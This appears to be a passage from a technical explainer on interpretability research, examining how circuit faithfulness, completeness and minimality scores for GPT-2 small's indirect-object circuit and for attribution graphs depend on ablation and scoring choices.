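The scores don't show whether B always works alongside A in the intact model or is inactive until A fails. If it is inactive until then, the model isn't using B for the task in any ordinary sense, and a description of the model's normal operation could reasonably leave B out. Niels and Iván, who examined the three criteria as part of a training program for alignment researchers, work through a version of this case in which one head suppresses its own backup. They say there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include backups. That choice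 probably depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to disable a behavior needs to know about the backups even if they are usually inactive.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalize the problem by describing circuits as combinations of logic gates. Heads A and B form an OR gate, in which one input is enough to produce the output. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will keep one input to each OR gate and drop the others, because the extra inputs make the circuit bigger without making it more faithful. Most automated methods for finding circuits search this way, so we should expect them to produce incomplete circuits wherever a model has redundant parts.

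Chen and colleagues also use a simpler test of completeness, because researchers can only try a few of the possible subsets K. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether performance collapses. In the two-head example, this test reveals the same fault, since the model still scores 1 without A. But an incomplete circuit can also pass. If A and B were both necessary, removing A would break the model, so a circuit containing only A would pass even though it couldn't produce the answer by itself.

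### How the circuit scored

The full model's average logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's is 0.46 lower. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

"Interpretability in the Wild" compares the full circuit with a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. The naïve circuit has half as many heads, but its average score is closer to the model's, falling short by only 0.1. A likely reason is that it omits the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score. Someone who judged by faithfulness alone would choose the naïve circuit and miss the negative and backup heads.

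The case for the larger circuit depends on completeness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed one class of heads at a time, and ran a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model.

Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads left only small gaps between the 26-head circuit and the model, while the naïve circuit did much worse than the model after the same removals. This is the best evidence that the extra heads belong in the explanation. However, the greedy search found subsets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The naïve circuit did about equally badly on this test.

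A gap of 3.09 is nearly the whole of the circuit's normal score. The removals could have produced it by disabling the circuit while leaving the model almost unaffected, although other combinations of effects could produce the same gap. The four subsets listed in the paper each contain four to seven heads from several classes. One consists of a Negative Name Mover, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret these combinations, so they don't know what their incomplete circuit is missing.

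Random subsets may also be a weaker test than they seem. If every subset is equally likely, a random one contains 13 of the 26 heads on average. Removing that many probably damages every stage of the algorithm at once, and the circuit and the model can then get similar scores just because both are badly damaged. The greedy search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because it doesn't try every subset either.

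To test minimality, the researchers had to find a suitable K for each head. The table gives the range of scores in each class as a percentage of 3.56, calculated from the logit differences in the paper's appendix.

| Class | Heads | Minimality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 13–37% |
| Previous Token | 2 | 12–27% |
| Induction | 4 | 7–32% |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 5–22% |
| Name Mover | 3 | 6–10% |
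| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 22–26% |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 1–12% |

Every head scores at least 1% and so passes, but this threshold is low, and a head needs only one favorable K to meet it. Two of the backup heads change the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, after the removal of all the other heads that write names. A high score also doesn't always mean that a head helps, because the formula takes the absolute value. With two of the Name Movers already gone, removing the third raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counts in the head's favor.

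The appendix also lists the intact circuit at 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's performance rather than 87%. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Problems with the criteria, and stricter tests

The criteria themselves cause some of the difficulty. Niels and Iván point out that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, because the two formulas are the same when K is empty. A poor completeness score may therefore mean only that the circuit is unfaithful. Removing part of an "incomplete" circuit can even make it complete, if that part was reducing the circuit's performance.

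They object that the minimality test checks only one component at a time. Suppose head A performs the task perfectly, and two other components always output +1 and −1. These outputs cancel, so the pair has no effect. But removing just one of them ruins the answer, so each counts as necessary. The circuit of all three is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is the circuit containing only A. A circuit that passes all three tests therefore may not be the smallest one that does, or the only one.

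Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Under the first test, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Under the second, the performance of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. Under the third, removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, while two circuits deliberately built into small models passed them all.

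These standards are demanding. A circuit fails the first test if it is even slightly worse than the model on nearly every prompt. The paper also reports that the circuits found in trained models, including this one, are far from random subnetworks. The IOI heads therefore have a special role in the task, but other parts of the model are also involved.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit's largest omission is the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left all 12 running normally in every circuit test, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads together with those blocks. In separate tests, knocking out the first block made the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any one of the other eleven did little harm, but knocking out all eleven lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model again preferred the wrong name. The circuit doesn't explain what these eleven blocks contribute.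 The researchers also say they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads or the effect of the normalization steps.

The logit difference measures only how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so the circuit is meant to explain that preference and not why the model expects a name at all. On average, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations. The ablation method also does not isolate why the model expects a name, because a head's average output over the partner sentences can still carry the information that some name comes next.

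Averages can also hide differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. Suppose the model scores 5 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit scores 1 and 5. Both average 3, so the circuit appears perfectly faithful even though it is off by 4 on each prompt. The model's own performance does vary across prompts. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all nine million sentences that fit one of the two name orders in the original templates, and found that it fails for a substantial fraction of the names, such as Lisa.

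The 15 sentence templates use only 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, and nearly all describe one person giving something to another. The researchers used sentences from these templates both to find the circuit and to score it, so the scores do not measure how well the circuit performs on new kinds of sentences.

Wang and colleagues made one prediction about sentences outside the set they studied. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the increase. This supports the general idea that the model relies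 on repetition, but it is weaker evidence about the individual heads. The researchers admit that they could have found such examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

The evidence therefore supports a narrow claim about the task. On sentences from these templates, the circuit's heads account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name, provided that the MLP blocks are left intact. This does not fully explain how GPT-2 small performs the task.

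The indirect object identification circuit offers little support for claims about the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues say they chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which is a good reason to study it but makes it a poor sample of what GPT-2 small does. They compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species studied closely in the hope that the findings will also apply to others. The comparison works best for the phenomena they found unexpectedly, such as heads that compensate for one another and heads that lower the model's score for the right answer. Researchers can look for these in other tasks without assuming that the 26 heads or the three-step algorithm are typical.

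## How circuit scores depend on the test

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit depends on how they tested it. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with average values, tracked which token positions mattered, and averaged over prompts before dividing the circuit's score by the model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices on the same circuit and got substantially different percentages. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two were the same.

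### Zero, average or borrowed values

To test a circuit, researchers can replace all activations outside it with zeros (zero ablation), averages over many prompts (mean ablation) or values from one other prompt (resample ablation). The choice matters a lot for components that do the same thing on every prompt in the task.

Suppose component A's output depends on the prompt, while component B always outputs 5. A later component reads both and outputs max(0, A + B − 5). On one prompt, A outputs 3, so the later component also outputs 3. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains A and the later component but not B.

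| Test | Value used for B | Output | Share of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 3 | 100% |
| Circuit, zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Circuit, mean ablation | 5 | 3 | 100% |
| Circuit, resample ablation | 5 | 3 | 100% |

The circuit gets the worst possible score under zero ablation and a perfect one under the other two, and all three scores are correct. The later component can't work without B's constant 5, but B carries no information about the prompt. Whether B belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next. They recommend mean ablation for someone who takes that mechanism as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

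They found a real instance of the problem in a tiny transformer made with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into a transformer's weights, so the true mechanism is known. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's attention heads uses the position of each token, and this information is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection that carries it. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave that connection out.

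Conmy and colleagues had earlier graded three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and the methods appeared to make errors. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on individual connections, as the third already did. When they graded all three against the resample-ablation circuit, each method recovered it perfectly.

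Mean and resample ablation can also give different scores. If a component outputs −2 and 2 equally often, its mean is 0, a value it never outputs. Resampling uses a value the component does output, but on a different prompt, so it may not fit with the rest of the model's activations. For the IOI circuit, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole components. The score under mean ablation also rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts; Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

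### Nodes, edges and token positions

Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. If a circuit includes a head but only one of its outgoing connections, a node test leaves all the head's outgoing connections intact, but an edge test leaves only that one.

The edge test gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores even though it leaves less of the model intact, possibly because some of the connections it removes reduce the model's preference for the right name. A circuit can also specify the positions at which a head matters. The Duplicate Token Heads, for example, belong to the IOI circuit only at the second "John". Scores were consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ignored these position restrictions.

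Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Under this test, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors "Mary" over "John" by a wider margin than the full model does, so the circuit is missing something that normally reduces that margin.

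### Averaging before or after dividing

A percentage for a whole task requires both an average and a division, and the order matters. Suppose the model and the circuit have these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 100%, which hides the circuit's errors because they cancel out. Averaging the two percentages gives 187.5%. The model's own preference on prompt 2 is weak, so the error there gets far more weight.

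Wang and colleagues averaged across prompts before calculating the circuit's percentage score. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, which gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of their single-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

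Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by small numbers. They studied sentences in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, and searched for a separate circuit for each prompt so that no circuit had to be a compromise between prompts, but scores still varied widely. The worst relative errors occurred on prompts where the model had almost no preference, even though the absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. On one prompt, the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but around 80 for a larger one.

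This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't show that the IOI circuit matches the model on more typical prompts. Readers would need the absolute gaps to judge that. The division also causes problems outside the usual artificial tasks. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind single answers, reports that the normalized score is unreliable on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and proposes a different measure.

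### Keeping, removing or restoring the circuit

The tests so far run the model on an ordinary prompt and replace the activity of everything outside the circuit. Researchers can also replace the circuit's own activity and check that performance collapses. Or they can start from a paired prompt that has a different answer, or no answer, and copy in the circuit's activity from the ordinary prompt, which should restore performance.

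Restoring a circuit's activity is a more lenient test of whether the circuit is enough on its own than replacing the activity of everything outside it. The restored activity comes from a full run of the model, so it may already contain information that reached the circuit through outside components. Replacing outside activity blocks those routes.

The two directions also detect different components. Chen and colleagues describe OR gates, which need only one input; AND gates, which need all their inputs; and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The table shows what happens to a two-input gate when each input is 1 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the partner prompt.

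| Gate | Ordinary prompt, one input replaced | Partner prompt, one input restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| OR | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | Falls from 2 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

Replacing one input at a time reveals the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses those to OR gates, because any one input is enough to activate an OR gate. Restoring one input at a time reveals the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses those to AND gates. Most search methods only replace inputs, though some still find one input to an OR gate because the last one becomes essential once the search has discarded the others.

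Chen and colleagues therefore run both the replacement and restoration searches. They classify connections that only replacement finds as AND, those that only restoration finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. Combining the two sets recovers redundant connections that a single search would drop. They report that this makes the circuit more complete while keeping it faithful. They also report that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function. The backup heads in the IOI circuit fit this description.

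The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. If one has a lower threshold for what counts as an effect, it will find some ADDER connections that the other misses, and these will get the wrong label. Real components can also have partial effects, so researchers have to choose how small an effect must be to count as none.

### Which published circuits passed

None of these percentages has a natural pass mark. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tried to set one with the statistical tests that the IOI circuit failed. The table gives the results for all six circuits they tested. The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model, the independence test examines the model without the circuit, and the minimality test checks for unnecessary connections.

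| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

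None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test didn't detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

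The circuits fail the minimality test by different amounts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, but only about 20% of those in the IOI circuit. The IOI circuit's faithfulness went up and down as they removed more connections. They link this to attention heads that lower the right answer's score.

They also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This test is fairly easy to pass, because even a large random circuit will probably lack something the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit keeps each with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 20 only about 12% of the time. Outperforming random circuits of the same size is even easier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75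 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many connections, and every circuit ranks above all 100.

The results of removal tests also depended on the type of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a partner prompt, replacing the whole model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than replacing the circuit alone. Replacing everything produces the model's normal output for the partner prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of activity from two prompts. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

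### A shared benchmark

Nobody can tell whether search methods are improving if every study designs its own test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with standard tasks, models and scoring rules. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions.

MIB pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement values. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairing because the counterfactual largely determines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is easier than producing the right name outright.

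The benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Subtracting the empty score can change the percentage considerably. Suppose the model scores 4 and the circuit 3, and that the counterfactual makes the other name correct, so that the empty circuit scores −4. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 75%, while MIB's formula gives 7/8, or about 88%.

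Faithfulness defined this way can be above 1 if the circuit outscores the model, or below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives 59 scores for circuits tested on the same kind of data used to find them. All the circuits came from edge attribution patching, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. Seventeen of the scores were below 0.3, and four of those were zero or less.

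Mueller and colleagues then separate two goals that researchers often mix. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to reproduce the model's behavior, including whatever makes it worse. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
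- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

A method's CPR and CMD usually describe different circuits, although the names can suggest otherwise. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, report a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 for one method on GPT-2 small. A single series of circuits couldn't have both scores, because if faithfulness averages 2.24, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.24. The circuits differ because MIB ranks edges by signed score when it builds circuits for CPR but by absolute score for CMD, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) describe in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*.

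*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes the second measure, CMD, arguing that it penalizes methods for correctly finding components that hurt performance. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

A standard test also favors methods that search the way the test measures. Brunello and colleagues tried two versions of their search, which looks for complete paths from input to output. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, deleting a path's contribution gave a CPR of 0.72, while replacing it with the contribution from a counterfactual prompt, as MIB does, gave 2.24. Replacement brought no such gain on the larger Qwen-2.5 model, and they suspect this is because the search covered too few paths.

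### Noise from the choice of prompts

Even with the test fixed, a circuit depends on which prompts the researchers used. Automated methods usually give each edge a score averaged over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. The score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hurts.

Nikankin and colleagues scored the edges on ten samples of the data. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others, compared with 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. These percentages include every edge whose average score exceeded one millionth in magnitude, so many of the unstable edges may be too weak to matter. But a change of sign can determine whether an edge near the cutoff for inclusion enters the circuit.

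One remedy is to put a confidence interval around each edge's score and drop the edges whose sign is uncertain. In tests on six combinations of model and task, this improved CPR, which measures how well a method finds useful components, on all six. But it worsened CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, on four of them. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, CMD rose from 0.041 to 0.097.

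The intervals are also about three times too narrow. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten bootstrap samples (random samples of the original prompts, with repeats allowed) and divided the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10. That standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty, so dividing it understates that uncertainty. As a result, an edge can pass the filter even if new prompts could plausibly reverse its sign.

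Wu and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing how they score edges. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each, and measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. (Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 67%.) Their method produced overlaps at least as high as the leading alternative did, without making the circuits less faithful. Part of the instability therefore came from the scoring method rather than the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, now reports the overlap across three samples as standard.

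### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness both to describe circuits and to choose between them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the right kind of answer on held-out prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. The researchers measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, and checked how often the worse circuit scored higher. To estimate uncertainty, they repeated the comparison on random resamples of the prompts.

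The worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs when the circuits came from four automated methods on four language-model tasks. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits to be compared by swapping components in and out of published ones. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. On the IOI task, the rates were 6.1% under resample ablation, 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation.

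They attribute these reversals partly to the replacement values, which change the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit may then score well because it still works on unusual inputs. Restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings, which supports this explanation, although these were selected cases.

The comparison between types of ablation is less fair than it seems, because Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation to judge which circuit was better. Zero ablation can look worse just because it disagrees with resampling, even where resampling is wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the rates for automated methods, which used resampling both to score the circuits and to judge which was better. Some of those reversals may still be near-ties. In the experiment with edited IOI circuits, the wrongly preferred circuit gave the model's answer only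 2.75 percentage points less often on average. But not all the reversals were near-ties, since the same experiment produced 333 of at least five points across the four language-model tasks.

### Comparing two percentages

One could reply that a faithfulness score is meaningful once its test is stated. Miller and colleagues hold a version of this view, writing that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Zero and mean ablation give different scores because they test the circuit on different tasks, and researchers can specify which task they care about.

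The reply works well for choices that reflect a real difference in what someone wants explained. It works less well for choices such as the number of prompts in an average or the sample used to score edges. People who ask how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects don't want an explanation specific to seven prompts per template. These choices introduce error, and reporting them lets others repeat the measurement but doesn't make it more accurate. Researchers can also choose a test after seeing which one gives their circuit the best score, and readers couldn't detect this from a full description of the method.

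Two scores for the same circuit can differ because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit, and Geng and colleagues later reported 99%. The 87% is the share of the average logit difference that remains when averages replace the outputs of whole heads. The 99% is the share of held-out prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, tested by replacing edges with values from other prompts. The second score can be higher because a circuit can have a somewhat smaller logit difference in favor of "Mary" than the model does and still output "Mary" almost every time.

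The reader also needs to know which prompts supplied the replacement values, what counts as 0%, and whether the researchers averaged before dividing. Circuit size matters because a high score is usually easier to reach with a larger circuit. Sizes can themselves be hard to compare, since MIB counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges. The reader needs the spread across prompts and across samples to judge whether a gap of a few points is noise.

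Two published circuit scores rarely come from the same test, so the safest way to compare the circuits is to test both in the same way. For the same reason, averaging published faithfulness scores would be a poor way to estimate how well circuits explain language models in general.

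## What attribution graphs leave out

The error terms in an attribution graph guarantee that it matches the original model's output perfectly, so researchers can't judge the graph by its faithfulness, as they would a circuit. A reader needs to know how much of the output depends on those error terms, and how much of the rest remains in the published diagram.

Attribution graphs lose information at four stages. Researchers replace the MLP blocks with features that only approximate them, assign the approximation error to error nodes, prune most of the nodes and edges, and merge the remaining nodes into a few labeled groups. Published measurements cover every stage except the merging.

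### How well the features imitate the model

In one of two tests of how well the replacement model imitates the original, Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error terms and compared the two models' most likely next tokens. For the 18-layer research model, these matched 50% of the time. The test is strict, because an error in any layer can change the answer. It is also somewhat noisy, because the original model gave its top token a probability below 80% on these prompts. A second token may sometimes have been almost as likely, and a small error could then have changed which token ranked first. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which includes many tokens that are easy to predict.

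The other was to measure reconstruction error, the gap between the output of an MLP block and the features' imitation of it. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define for layer ℓ as

FVU(ℓ) = E‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² / E‖y(ℓ) − ȳ(ℓ)‖²

where y(ℓ) is the true output, ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation, ȳ(ℓ) is the block's mean output, and E is an average over tokens. A perfect imitation scores 0, and one that always gives the mean output scores 1.

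Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5% for their replacement for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, and 21.7% for their replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million. The best-known cases, the Dallas graph and the rhyming poems, come from Haiku, so they depend on the less accurate replacement.

Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and their best one left 27% of the variance in a block's output unexplained. Variance is based on squared lengths, so the error is larger than this figure suggests. The typical error is about half as long (√0.27 ≈ 0.52) as the output's typical deviation from its mean.

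An average over layers also doesn't show where the errors are largest. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in every layer of Qwen3, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Allowing the number to vary between layers reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues say that more abstract features are common in middle layers, while features for particular words are common near the input and output. If other models resemble Qwen3, transcoders are therefore least accurate in the layers where we would expect many of the abstract intermediate steps.

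Adding features reduces the unexplained variance slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features, although they tested only a fourfold range of sizes.

None of these percentages measures how much of the model's behavior is missing. In their survey of feature superposition, Shi and colleagues point out that a component can account for little of the variance in the model's activity and still have a large effect on its behavior. For instance, most of an MLP block's output after "John gave a drink to" might reflect grammar, while a small part helps determine which name comes next.

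### What goes into an error node

An attribution graph has one error node for each layer and token position. The transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers and averages 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt produces roughly 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes. Each error node represents the part of one MLP output that the features do not reconstruct, which could be a single missing concept or dozens.

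The missing part is partly predictable. In tests by Engels and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, as described by Shi and colleagues, the model's activity predicted the squared size of the error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Most texts that were hard for small autoencoders were also hard for larger ones. If the same is true of transcoders, error nodes will dominate on particular kinds of text, as they did on the scrambled request for malicious software, and a larger transcoder may not fix this.

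Error nodes can also contain information that the model needs. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features and, according to Shi and colleagues, severely disrupted the model when they removed the error nodes for the residual stream. Removing the error nodes for attention layers and MLP blocks did less harm. This milder result is more relevant to attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, which have error nodes only for MLP blocks.

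### Measuring influence through a graph

A node can affect the output through many routes, so measuring the error nodes' share requires adding up the indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight. They then divide each edge by the total of all the edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, in which the entry for target v and source u is the share of v's input that comes directly from u. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths of two steps, multiplying again gives paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence along all paths is

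B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The two expressions are equal because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. If a graph covers several possible output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

They use B to calculate two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Only tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other, and the token and error shares add up to 1.

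The graph completeness score is more lenient. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of the input that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (This is different from the completeness of a circuit.)

A small graph shows how the two scores differ. Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature takes 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node.

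| Path to the output | Influence |
|---|---|
| Token → feature → output | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| First error node → feature → output | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Second error node → output | 0.30 |

The replacement score is 0.42. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.7, while the feature has a weight of 0.7, equal to its influence on the output, and a share of 0.6. The weighted average is

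(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.12 / 1.7 ≈ 0.66

The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit to a feature that receives input from an error node. It counts the feature as a valid input to the output and scores the feature's own inputs separately, whereas the replacement score excludes everything that reaches the feature from an error node.

The example follows the appendix of "Cross-Layer TopK", which averages over only the features and the output. If a program also included the token and the two error nodes, and treated them as fully explained because none of their input comes from errors, the same graph would score much higher, at 2.12/2.7, or about 0.79. Completeness scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both average over the same kinds of node.

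The replacement score falls as paths get longer because error nodes can contribute at every step. If they supply 10% of the input at each step, the share that comes from the prompt is 90% after one step but 59% after five. The completeness score is 90% in both cases. A deep model can therefore have a much lower replacement score than a shallow one even if the features work equally well at each step.

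Taking absolute values can also overstate the features' contribution. Suppose a node receives +5 and −5 from two features and +1 from an error node. The features cancel out, so the node's net input comes entirely from the error node, but the scores count 10/11 of the input, or 91%, as coming from the features. Neither score is a share of the model's answer in the ordinary sense.

The scores also don't measure whether a graph explains the attention patterns. If all the influence on the output in a graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt came directly from the earlier token "Sally", both scores would be 1, even though the graph wouldn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

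### Published scores

The figures people quote most often, a replacement score of 0.61 and a graph completeness score of 0.80, come from one graph, built with cross-layer transcoders that have 10 million features. The prompt is a stock phrase from patent documents, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Per-layer transcoders, also with 10 million features in total, scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. In their survey, Shi and colleagues present these numbers as a general comparison of the two kinds of transcoder, without mentioning that they come from a single prompt.

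Cross-layer transcoders improved the replacement score far more than the completeness score, probably because they shorten the paths. On another prompt, the analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the two replacement scores. Shorter paths are easier to read, but if the original model takes the longer route, the higher replacement score partly reflects steps that the graph has skipped.

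Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 prompts from pretraining text. Switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

More recent scores come from open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a graph completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. It doesn't state which prompts were used to calculate these scores. One example graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2, has a replacement score of 0.77.

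In a more controlled comparison, Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base that differ in how they limit the number of active features, then scored all four on the same 100 prompts.

| Limit on active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
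| A fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| A fixed total for each training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| A fixed total for each token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

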